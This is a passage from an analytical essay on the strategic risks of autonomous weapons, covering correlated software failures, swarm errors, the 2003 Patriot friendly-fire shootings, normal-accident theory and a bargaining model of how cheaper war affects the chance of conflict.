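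The table applies the rule to the main alleged risks. The entries are judgments about how each risk would arise, not about how large it is or whether it is real.

| Alleged risk | Does it arise with unguided munitions? | With guided munitions? | With remotely operated weapons? | Mainly a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional attacks threaten a rival's nuclear forces | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Precision |
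| Leaders attack more readily because few bystanders will die | No | Yes | Yes | Precision |
| Leaders attack more readily because none of their own people are in danger | Sometimes | Often, as with cruise missiles | Yes | Uncrewed weapons |
| Small states and armed groups get the weapon | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Cheap weapons, though autonomy adds software that is easy to copy |
| A strike on the wrong target provokes retaliation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any weapon |
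| Rivals race to match each other's weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any weapon with a clear advantage, though autonomy adds a race to remove human delay |
| Opposing weapons set each other off before people can intervene | No | No | Hardly, since a person orders each attack | Autonomy |
| One software fault causes many wrong attacks at once | No | Partly | Partly | Shared software, more so with autonomy |
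| A handful of people can direct a mass killing | No | No | Not without many operators | Autonomy |

Altmann and Sauer conclude that autonomous weapons are destabilising, but they don't attribute every effect they discuss to autonomy. They expect autonomous weapons to intensify an older problem, the overlap between conventional and nuclear forces, which they trace to the precision munitions and bunker-busting warheads of the 1990s and 2000s. The preamble to New START, a US–Russian treaty limiting nuclear weapons, already mentions the effect of conventionally armed ballistic missiles on strategic stability. Altmann and Sauer also attribute the avoidance of casualties to uncrewed systems in general. But they think the danger of two swarms reacting to each other within a split second comes from handing control to software.

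Aguirre warns that autonomous weapons would make the United States even more willing to strike targets in other countries, because the weapons would kill fewer bystanders. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that this would probably happen even if autonomous weapons were banned, since human-piloted microdrones offer most of the same advantages, except in "rare circumstances when the signal can be blocked". Where jamming is routine, as in Ukraine, autonomy accounts for more of the risk than Aguirre allowed.

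In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) points out that hypersonic missiles might also hurry decisions about nuclear weapons. A person can choose a hypersonic missile's target, so time pressure alone isn't a risk specific to autonomy. Horowitz considers AI unique in combining speed with overconfidence and with leaving judgment to an algorithm. He writes mainly about AI in nuclear forces, and acknowledges that there is too little evidence in that area for an empirical assessment.

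The rule is harder to apply to risks that have several causes. Altmann and Sauer list three features that together could tempt a government to attack first: no soldiers in danger, low cost, and swarms that are difficult to defend against. They say none of the three would introduce anything radically new on its own. If the temptation requires all three, removing autonomous coordination would eliminate it, but so would making each drone cost a million dollars. The risk would then depend on autonomy, but we couldn't attribute any particular share of it to autonomy.

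Comparisons between autonomous and piloted weapons also depend on what we hold constant. A thousand remotely operated drones attacking at once need something like a thousand pilots, and few armed groups have that many. If we compare a thousand autonomous drones with a thousand piloted ones, we assume the piloted force has enough pilots, and the two may look about equally dangerous. If both forces have the same number of people instead, the autonomous force is far bigger. We have to hold the number of people constant to test whether autonomy lets a few people do more harm, but we should hold the number of drones constant to test whether software makes worse decisions than pilots.

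Finally, the benefits and risks of autonomous weapons need to be measured against the same alternative. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 30% reduction in conventional deaths comes entirely from guidance, and that q is 1.00% with unguided munitions, 1.02% with guided or remotely operated ones and 1.03% with autonomous ones. Compared with unguided munitions, autonomous weapons prevent 300 expected deaths a year but add 300 by raising q. Compared with guided munitions, they prevent none and add 100. An advocate who compares their accuracy with that of old bombs, but their dangers with those of modern drones, counts the lives saved by guidance as a benefit of autonomy while leaving out the risk that guidance adds. A critic can make the opposite mistake by comparing their accuracy with that of a careful drone pilot and their dangers with those of unguided shells.

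The effect of a ban on autonomous weapons depends on which weapons armies would actually use instead. If they would use remotely operated drones, the ban would do almost nothing to reduce the risks that come from precision or from weapons being uncrewed.

### Dignity first or stability first

Campaigners have mostly emphasised harm to victims. In a statement for a UN meeting, Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that autonomous weapons threaten the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, the two standards in the Martens Clause.

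Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, want campaigners to put human dignity first. They mainly criticize a different humanitarian argument, that autonomous weapons can't distinguish civilians from soldiers. Campaigners naturally turned to this argument because they had condemned landmines and cluster bombs as indiscriminate, and both campaigns ended in treaties. But better software could make the argument obsolete. It also seems to permit killing soldiers by machine, and it could lead to restrictions rather than a ban, such as rules that still allow the weapons at sea, where there are few civilians. The objection from dignity avoids these problems. Rosert and Sauer add that people react to autonomous weapons mostly at a visceral level, so an appeal to dignity should work well with the public.

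They don't reject the strategic argument, and say they favour using "whatever valid argument there is". Frank Sauer also wrote an article with Altmann in which they complain that the effect on strategic stability had received comparatively little systematic attention. In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), Sauer argues that the strategic and ethical risks together outweigh the military benefits. So Sauer, at least, accepts both arguments, and the disagreement is about which to lead with.

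Ruhl (2022), in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, disagrees with the campaigners more sharply. Ruhl wrote for Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropic donors, and so asked where additional money would do the most good. Founders Pledge's summary of the investigation, *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, states that the largest organisations concentrate on humanitarian issues and leave strategic threats relatively neglected. It recommends working with the states most likely to use the weapons, and it prefers confidence-building measures to a legally binding ban. Confidence-building measures are arrangements, such as regular talks and shared information, that rivals use to avoid a war neither wants.

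In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) see a "prevailing preoccupation" with AI in the conduct of war and want more attention paid to AI in the decision to go to war. In just war theory, this is a shift from *jus in bello*, the rules for fighting, to *jus ad bellum*, the rules for resorting to force. They describe two ways AI could affect that decision. An automated defence could start a conflict by itself, for example when autonomous underwater vehicles from two navies interact in a way neither navy intended. Or a program could advise leaders who then make the decision themselves.

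If a president starts a war on a program's mistaken advice, that isn't a risk of autonomous weapons, because the mistake is the same whether the army then fires shells or releases drones. Founders Pledge includes early-warning and decision-support systems in its assessment. These systems may well be more dangerous than any drone, but a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't remove them. People arguing about "military AI" often don't distinguish them from autonomous weapons.

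Ruhl's claim of neglect was probably more accurate in 2022 than it is now, at least for research. Horowitz mentions a growing number of studies on AI and strategic stability over the last five years. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, also aims to go beyond battlefield tactics and the ethics of autonomous weapons to matters such as the balance between attack and defence. But we can't infer from the number of studies how much campaigning or diplomacy has changed.

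Diplomats still discuss the two concerns partly in separate forums. The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which Rosert and Sauer describe as a framework concerned with humanitarian law. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI and international peace and security, in which it asked for views with a specific focus on areas *other than* lethal autonomous weapons (Acheson 2025). This division avoids duplicated work, but it could leave the strategic effects of autonomous weapons to a forum focused mainly on protecting victims. Some organisations combine the two concerns. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in a paper calling for negotiations in 2026, warned of risks to civilians and to global security in the same sentence.

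The choice of emphasis matters in practice because the two arguments apply to different weapons. A gun turret that automatically shoots prisoners who cross a fence is a very clear case for the dignity objection, but it is unlikely to start a war between major powers, so a treaty designed around nuclear stability might not cover it. An underwater drone that hunts submarines in the open ocean endangers few civilians, so a treaty designed around victims might permit it. Yet such drones are among the weapons that worry strategists most, because several countries hide their nuclear missiles in the open ocean.

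Strategic arguments seem more likely to persuade the governments building these weapons, since an accidental war would hurt them too. But they also give those governments more room to negotiate. If the only problem is instability, a hotline or a limit on where drones may patrol could be enough, though neither would address the objection that a machine shouldn't decide to kill someone.

### Is strategic danger just individual harm added up?

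One could object that the separation is artificial. Everyone who dies in a nuclear war is an individual, and each of those deaths is as bad as a death from a drone strike. On this view, strategic risk is only the risk of harm to many individuals.

This is largely right about why strategic risk matters, but the two kinds of harm have different causes and require different evidence. Suppose one strike kills three insurgents in a remote desert and another kills three crew members on a rival nuclear power's patrol boat. The harm to the victims is the same, but the chance of a wider war is very different, and we couldn't learn that by studying the victims. A strike that destroys an empty radar station can kill nobody and still start a war in which artillery kills thousands, none of whom would be counted as killed by autonomous weapons.

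The objection is stronger for mass killing by the weapons themselves. If somebody released 100,000 armed drones on a city, the strategic danger and the weapons would have the same victims, and adding up individual deaths would give the total. But the case would be strategic because so few people could order and carry out the killing, and the total would leave that out. A seizure of power might involve hardly any deaths, so neither a count of victims nor the expected-deaths formula would reflect the danger.

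### Can a wrong be traded against a probability?

Another objection, from the opposite direction, is that if it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill a person, it seems perverse to include that person's death in the same calculation as small changes in the probability of nuclear war. Rosert and Sauer value the dignity argument partly because it resists challenges based on consequences.

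One way to account for the wrong of killing by machine is to give it a weight. Suppose that in the worked example autonomous weapons cause all 35,000 conventional deaths, and that people cause all 50,000 deaths in the war fought without them. If a death by machine is more than about 1.43 times as bad as a death by human hand (50,000 divided by 35,000), autonomous weapons are worse even before counting strategic risk. Someone who found death by machine only slightly worse would still accept them. But someone who thinks killing by machine is forbidden will reject any weight, just as most people would refuse to say how many lives would justify torturing a child.

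One could also accept probabilities but refuse to add them up across people. Suppose the 300 additional expected deaths from nuclear war are spread evenly over 300 million people, so that each faces an extra risk of one in a million a year. Suppose also that the 300 lives saved are among a million people near the front, so that each person's risk falls by 300 in a million. If we compare people one at a time, those near the front have much more at stake, and we should use the new weapons for their sake. This reasoning has some appeal, but it implies that a danger matters less when the same number of expected deaths is spread over more people, which seems mistaken, most clearly in the case of nuclear war.

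Separating the two harms doesn't require anyone to trade one for the other. A person who believes that machines must never decide to kill can leave the calculation aside and still count strategic risk as another reason for a ban. That principle conflicts with reducing strategic risk only if autonomous weapons make war or nuclear escalation less likely. If they lowered the nuclear share in the example from 1.00% to 0.97%, a government that refused them on principle would be accepting 300 more expected deaths a year from nuclear war alone.

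## What do shared software and networks add?

Suppose an army fires 1,000 shells, and each has a 1% chance of hitting the wrong target, whatever happens to the others. On average, ten shells will hit the wrong target. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the number typically strays from that average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. The number of wrong hits will usually be between 4 and 16, and the chance of 20 or more is about 1 in 300.

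Now suppose the army launches 1,000 drones that all run the same program, and the program has a fault with a 1% chance of appearing in that day's conditions. If the fault appears, every drone attacks the wrong target; otherwise, none does. The average number of wrong hits is again ten, but the standard deviation is about 100. The chance of 1,000 wrong hits is 1%, compared with 0.01 to the power of 1,000 for the shells, which is effectively zero.

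Whether a shared fault is more dangerous than independent ones depends on how many stray hits a rival will tolerate. If the rival would go to war over a single stray hit, the shells are much more dangerous, because at least one will almost certainly go astray. But states have usually tolerated isolated accidents. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) note in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that accidents have often raised tensions between countries but have not led to escalation. If the rival would overlook 20 stray hits but retaliate after 100, the shells practically never provoke retaliation, while the drones provoke it 1% of the time. The rival would also find it harder to believe that 1,000 simultaneous strikes were a mistake.

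Real weapons fall somewhere between these extremes. If the errors of any two weapons have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation for n weapons with error rate p is

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

In a large fleet, even a slight tendency for weapons to fail together makes the total number of errors vary much more. For 1,000 weapons with a 1% error rate, a correlation of 0.01 between errors raises the standard deviation of that total from 3 to 10, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 32.

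Failures in older weapons can also be correlated. Wrong coordinates affect every shell a crew fires, and guided bombs share software that can fail in all of them. But a faulty guided bomb usually misses the place a person chose, whereas a faulty autonomous weapon can pick a different target, possibly many kilometres away. Remotely operated drones may also run identical software, but their pilots judge each target separately.

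### Where shared faults come from

Recognition software learns from labelled examples, and every copy has the same gaps in its training. If the examples included no ambulances covered in snow, the whole fleet may misclassify ambulances after the first snowfall. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, points out that machine learning needs very large data sets, which may not exist for some military purposes.

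Ordinary code can also fail in unfamiliar conditions. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) recounts that on the first deployment of American F-22 fighters to the Pacific, all the onboard computer systems on eight of them shut down when they crossed the International Date Line. The Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Testing had not revealed the fault, although everybody knew about the date line.

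A bad update can introduce a fault into weapons that worked the day before. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An army could make the same mistake with its drones, and in wartime it would have a strong reason to update them quickly because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage and jamming. Delaying updates is risky too. In 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Its software had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) reports that specialists knew of the error and had written a patch, but did not treat the patch as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without a restart.

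Enemies can also cause shared failures deliberately. They can hack the software or its communications, or spoof the software by feeding it false data, such as a fake GPS signal or a pattern painted on a roof that makes a neural network misidentify the building. They can also exploit predictable behaviour, for example by luring drones towards decoys. Horowitz and his co-authors also describe data poisoning, which corrupts the examples a system learns from. They wrote in 2019 that the spoofing of neural networks had no known solution, though training could reduce the problem.

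In the example of the 1,000 drones, the fault appears by chance. An enemy who discovers a fault can wait to exploit it until it will do the most harm, so the 1% figure would be a poor guide to the risk for a fleet under attack. Enemies can hack remotely operated drones too, but a pilot who sees friendly vehicles on the screen can hold fire. Scharre similarly argues that soldiers will probably ignore a radio message telling them to attack their own side, while software may carry out the order.

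An army could cut the radio link to keep hackers out, but malware can still enter during maintenance, for instance on a USB drive. The army would also lose its means of regaining control.

### Errors inside a swarm

In a swarm, one drone's error can mislead others that would not have made it themselves. Suppose each of 100 drones has a 0.1% chance per hour of mistaking something harmless for a target. If a report from one drone is enough to send the whole swarm, the chance of a mistaken mass attack is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5% an hour. Requiring reports from three drones lowers the chance to about 0.015%, provided that the drones make their mistakes independently. They probably don't if they run identical software, because when one drone mistakes a tractor for a tank, the next is likely to do the same, at least from a similar angle.

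There is no record of such swarms in combat, so the closest evidence comes from crewed ships that share radar data. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. Ding discusses a reconstruction by Kristen Dotterway, a Navy officer, that may explain the mistake. Aegis assigns a track number to each aircraft it follows. It may have switched the airliner to a number entered by another American ship, then given the old number to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier far away. When the *Vincennes* crew asked about the old number, they would have received the data for the landing plane.

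This explanation is uncertain, because the crew may instead have misread the airliner's shrinking distance as its altitude. If the explanation is correct, the network turned a harmless relabelling into a false report about a target. The crew still had about four minutes between detecting the aircraft and deciding to fire, whereas an autonomous swarm could act on such a report in seconds.

Networks can also correct errors. A drone that can't tell whether a vehicle is a bus could use data from a second drone with a better view. Whether sharing data makes a swarm safer depends on whether its drones check each other's reports or accept them without checking.

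### How much damage before someone can intervene?

Paul Scharre, who earlier played a leading role in Pentagon policy on autonomous systems, bases his account of operational risk on "damage potential", the harm a weapon could do between when it starts to fail and when a person can correct it. This depends on the weapon's explosive power, targets, range, ammunition and speed of attack, and on how long correction takes. Scharre argues that because copies of a weapon are likely to share a fault, an army should add up the damage potential of all the copies in use at the same time.

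Scharre compares two weapons that attack radar transmitters. The HARM, an American missile that a crew fires at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes. Israel's Harpy can search from the air for more than two and a half hours. If an army were launching 100 of either weapon an hour, then discovered a fault and stopped, seven or eight HARMs would still be in the air, compared with about 250 Harpies, and it may be impossible to recall any of them. Each Harpy can hit only one wrong target, but a reusable autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out.

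If an operator had to approve each of that drone's attacks, the drone could still hit a wrong target, but the operator could then refuse to approve another attack. This is the main reason Scharre thinks an autonomous weapon can be more dangerous than a human-controlled one even if it makes fewer mistakes. People often judge the same situation differently, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once.

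Armies also have to decide in advance what a drone should do if it loses contact. In Scharre's terms, a "fail-safe" drone attacks only targets that a person has already approved, a "fail-dangerous" one may also defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets. Jamming is a major reason to want a fail-deadly drone, but it also prevents anyone from sending the drone new orders if there is a truce or someone discovers a fault.

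Damage potential measures how bad a failure could be, not how likely it is, so two weapons with the same damage potential can carry very different risks. Still, Scharre is right that a low failure rate isn't enough to make a fleet safe, because the fleet may have millions of chances to fail. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, two million encounters with friendly forces would produce about 200 mistaken attacks.

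### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems, serious accidents are inevitable in the long run. These systems are complex, so their parts affect each other in ways nobody anticipated, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called the resulting disasters "normal accidents" because, though they may be rare, they follow from how the system is built.

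Perrow's standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck relief valve.

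Autonomous weapons could meet both of Perrow's conditions, especially if they are networked. Their software interacts with a battlefield that nobody can fully describe in advance, and one mistaken identification can lead straight to the next attack. The enemy also tries to make them fail, and they may react to rival algorithms their designers have never seen. Scharre recommends human approval partly because it loosens the coupling, much as an exchange's circuit breaker stops trading when prices fall too fast.

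The weakness of Perrow's theory is that an "inevitable" accident could happen next year or in 500 years. Some organisations also run complex, dangerous systems with very few accidents. Researchers call these high-reliability organisations, and attribute their success to constant attention to small failures and deference to experienced staff. Scharre's example is the US Navy's submarine force, which lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. After one of these, the *Thresher*, sank in 1963, the Navy began a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE. As of 2016, it had never lost a submarine certified under the programme. But Scharre doubts that every military unit in every country could match this record with autonomous weapons. Even with submarines, the Soviet and Russian navies have had far more accidents than the US Navy.

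### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. A Patriot battery uses radar to detect and classify objects in the air, then fires missiles at those it identifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the attack, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot since the late 1970s, warned against relying on the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces that mode to Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little risk of hitting a friendly plane.

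The first shooting happened early on 23 March, local time. A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they accepted the classification and fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

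The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) identified many contributing causes. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were far broader than the threat from Iraq required. The battery's crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the battery lacked the codes for one of the identification signals that coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. If the battery's crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

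A few days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy battery and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado shooting, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so they could not fire without a further order. But Hawley says the batteries stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. On 2 April, one battery reported an incoming missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He or she meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor had no missile to hit, and its seeker apparently found a US Navy F/A-18 nearby. The interceptor killed the pilot, Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White had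 named avoiding Patriots as one of his main concerns in his last email home.

Accounts of this second shooting differ. The Washington Post (2004) reported the official finding that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Hawley instead describes a false signal that had nothing to do with the plane. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to call off the attack after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. According to an Army briefing reported by CBS-11, a Texas television station, a Patriot battery in Jordan had already seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but this information was not shared.

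The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles because it engaged all nine that threatened the areas it defended. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles, so even a very unlikely error could kill friendly crews. The board found that the main electronic identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air-defence units shared too little information. It also called the Patriot's operating procedures "largely automatic" and recommended giving operators more control.

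Perrow's theory explains some of this well. The standby order was a safety measure, but combined with automatic mode it made an instruction to get ready work as an instruction to fire. Ding accepts that the Patriot was complex and tightly coupled, but puts more weight on predictable flaws that developers left in place. The manufacturer, Raytheon, gathered most feedback from soldiers only when the design was nearly finished and hard to change. Hawley's early warning and the poor results in exercises support Ding, at least in the Tornado case. But whether a flaw was foreseeable matters little for shared failure, because every copy of the system has the flaw until someone removes it.

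The Patriot cases are weaker evidence of mass failure. All the batteries had similar software and training, yet there were only two shootings among what may have been millions of chances. People also intervened after each one, first with the standby order and then by requiring the batteries to get Air Force permission before firing. Scharre argues that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more aircraft. This is plausible for the fault behind the Tornado shooting, which could have recurred, but less so for the unusual combination of events that killed White.

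The operators also probably had little real control. A person had to approve the attack on the Tornado, but that person had a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system, so the approval was close to a formality. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

### Can armies prevent mass failures?

Testing is the most obvious precaution, but it reveals less when weapons share the same faults. If a weapon passes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an army therefore needs about 30,000 successful independent trials. Flying 1,000 identical drones over the same range 30 times doesn't meet that requirement, because drones that share a fault will all pass in conditions that don't trigger it. For finding shared faults,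 those flights are closer to 30 trials than to 30,000. Varied simulations help, but only with conditions that somebody has thought to simulate. CNAS warns that governments may cut testing short if they fear that a rival will deploy first.

Limits on where and how long a weapon operates cap the damage from a fault, though they don't make a fault less likely. A drone whose battery lasts 20 minutes can't attack anything an hour away, whatever its software does. A boundary written into the software is less reliable, since hackers might remove it and a false GPS signal might shift it. An army could also launch its 1,000 drones in waves of 50 and check the results of each wave before sending the next. A shared fault would then cause at most 50 wrong attacks instead of 1,000. But the army would lose the advantage of overwhelming a defence with numbers, and jamming might stop the results from getting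 back.

Another precaution is to run different software on different drones. Suppose the army divides its 1,000 drones into four groups of 250, each with its own software and an independent 1% chance of failure. The average number of wrong strikes is still ten. The chance that all 1,000 drones fail falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million, but the chance that at least one group fails rises to nearly 4%. This is a good trade if 1,000 wrong strikes would start a war and 250 would not.

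The calculation assumes that the four programs fail independently, which is optimistic. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers separately write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance, presumably because different people found the same parts of the problem difficult. Leveson later supervised McCarthy's thesis on the Tornado shooting, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), which similarly criticises risk estimates that treat the events leading to an accident as independent. Recognition programs that learned from the same photographs of tanks would probably make many of the same mistakes, even if different companies wrote them.

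Another objection is that human forces are far from independent. Soldiers share maps, orders and training, and a false intelligence report can mislead a whole army. On the same day as the Tornado shooting, an American A-10 attack plane fired on US Marines at Nasiriyah. The US Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) lists poor communications and a changed battle plan among the causes, and reports that the pilots acted appropriately on the information they had. An autonomous weapon with the same information might have done no better.

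This objection shows that human errors are positively correlated, and the formula for the standard deviation shows that even a low correlation matters. But people who receive the same bad order don't all respond the same way. Some see that the target looks wrong and ask for confirmation, and word of a mistake can reach the others before they fire. Identical programs with the same data vary much less in their responses, although an army could build in some variation.

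Human supervision also helps less when people react slowly, since a swarm could complete its whole attack in under five minutes. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* quotes the Navy's finding that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

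## Do they make it easier to start a war?

Autonomous weapons could make war more likely even if their software never failed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that as machines replace soldiers, an attacker loses fewer lives in an offensive war, so its leaders face less political backlash from their own public.

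To keep this risk separate from harm to victims, they assume that the weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional war does. They consider this optimistic. They think greater precision wouldn't solve the problem, and more capable weapons would make it worse because they could replace more soldiers.

They expect the effect to depend on the opponent. A strong state that invades a weak one would face less protest at home. Between equally strong states, sending machines into a disputed area would look like a modest step, so small clashes would become more common, and some might escalate. Defense Priorities' *Rise of the AI Soldiers* (2026) gives the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. It would take nerve for the US Navy to send a crewed ship through. Sending an uncrewed submersible would feel less confrontational, and so would sinking it.

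### The bargaining model of war

Political scientists often analyse such claims with the bargaining model of war, whose best-known version James Fearon published in 1995. War is wasteful, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement ends it. The model is meant to explain why they sometimes fight instead.

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each. A would win a war for the whole territory with probability 0.6. Fighting would leave each side 0.2 worse off, whoever wins. War is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 to A and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to B, so both prefer a peaceful split to war if A's share is between 0.4 and 0.8. An even split is within this range, so neither has reason to fight.

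If machines cut A's cost to 0.05, war becomes worth 0.55 to A. The even split now gives A less than it could expect from fighting, so it no longer holds. But B can still prevent a war by offering A 0.6. That is more than A could expect from fighting, and it leaves B with 0.4, twice what B could expect from a war. So in the model, a fall in A's costs gives A better terms, and it leads to war only if something stops the two from agreeing on them.

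B may not know how far A's cost of war has fallen, and this could prevent a deal. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A's machines work well enough to cut A's cost to 0.05, and a 70% chance that the cost is still 0.2. If B offers 0.55, A accepts either way and B keeps 0.45. If B offers only 0.4, A accepts if its machines work poorly, leaving B with 0.6, and fights if they work well, leaving B with 0.2. The lower offer gives B an average of 0.48, so B does better by making it, despite the 30% chance of war. B would offer 0.55 only if it thought the chance that A's machines work well was above 37.5%.

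A can't easily convince B that its machines are good by announcing it, because A would say the same if they were poor. A demonstration might persuade B but would also help B prepare a defence. This problem may be worse with autonomous weapons than with tanks, because much of an autonomous weapon's performance depends on software, which nobody can count or photograph.

The two sides may also disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its own chance at 70% and B puts A's chance at 55%. If each side's losses from fighting equal 0.2 of the value of what is in dispute, A demands at least 0.5 and B will concede up to 0.75, so both would accept any split in that range. If machines cut each side's losses to 0.05, A demands at least 0.65 and B will concede only 0.6, so no split satisfies both. In general, a deal exists as long as the gap between the two estimates is no larger than the two sides'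 combined losses, so when losses are lower, a smaller disagreement can rule out a deal. New weapons that nobody has used in a large war probably also widen the gap.

A third obstacle is that a state can't bind itself to keep a promise once it has grown stronger. If state A leads in autonomous weapons but expects state B to catch up, A may attack now because it doubts that B would later keep to terms agreed today.

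The table shows how machines change the range of peaceful settlements when both sides agree on A's chance of winning.

| Case | A's chance of winning | A's cost | B's cost | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers on both sides | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| Machines cut A's cost | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.55 to 0.80 |
| Machines cut both costs | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
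| Machines help A win but save it nothing | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.55 to 0.95 |

In the last case, A's threshold rises to 0.55, as it does when A's cost falls, even though the machines spare none of A's soldiers. A will demand a revision because the range of possible deals has shifted, but the range is as wide as before. Lower costs are more dangerous in this respect because they also narrow the range, which leaves less room for error.

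### Which costs do machines reduce?

Soldiers' lives are only part of the cost of war. An attacker may also face sanctions, a wrecked economy, bombardment of its own cities or nuclear retaliation. If deaths among A's soldiers account for 0.03 of its cost of 0.2, replacing them all with autonomous weapons lowers the cost to 0.17, and A still prefers the even split to war. The argument that these weapons make war easier to start is therefore strongest for raids, patrols and attacks on weak states, where casualties may be the main deterrent, and weakest for a full-scale war between nuclear powers.

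The opponent can also raise A's cost of war again. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, applies bargaining theory to remotely piloted vehicles and predicts that conflicts will become more frequent but less decisive. Fighting normally helps to end a war because each side learns how much the other is willing to suffer. A state that risks only machines reveals little about its willingness to suffer, so the war lasts longer. Its opponent cannot kill its soldiers on the battlefield and so has more reason to attack its civilians. Simmons-Edler and colleagues likewise expect weaker states to turn to terrorism and assassination as a deterrent. A credible threat of such attacks could push A's cost back towards 0.2 and preserve the old settlement, but civilians would then face the danger that soldiers used to face.

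One might object that the same argument applies to body armour, field hospitals and long-range missiles, which also save soldiers' lives, yet few people want to abolish them to keep leaders cautious. Simmons-Edler and colleagues do recommend something close to this for autonomous weapons. They want armies to use them only alongside a meaningful human presence on the battlefield, partly so that aggressors still risk losing soldiers. This would expose soldiers, including those defending their own country, to danger that machines could spare them. A possible reply is that armour reduces casualties while machines could nearly eliminate them, and a government may behave differently when it expects none of its soldiers to die. This is a plausible claim about how leaders behave, but we can't confirm it from the model.

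Machines may also help defenders. Suppose an ally of B could cut A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.35 by joining the war, but its government is unwilling to risk its soldiers. If machines make that government more willing to fight, A has to consider the chance that the ally will join. With A's own cost at 0.05, a 20% chance of this lowers A's expected chance of winning to 0.55 and its threshold to 0.5. If the ally is any more likely to join, the even split is safe again. Whether a lower cost of war leads to more attacks therefore depends partly on which other states can also fight at low cost.

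### Evidence from drones and public opinion

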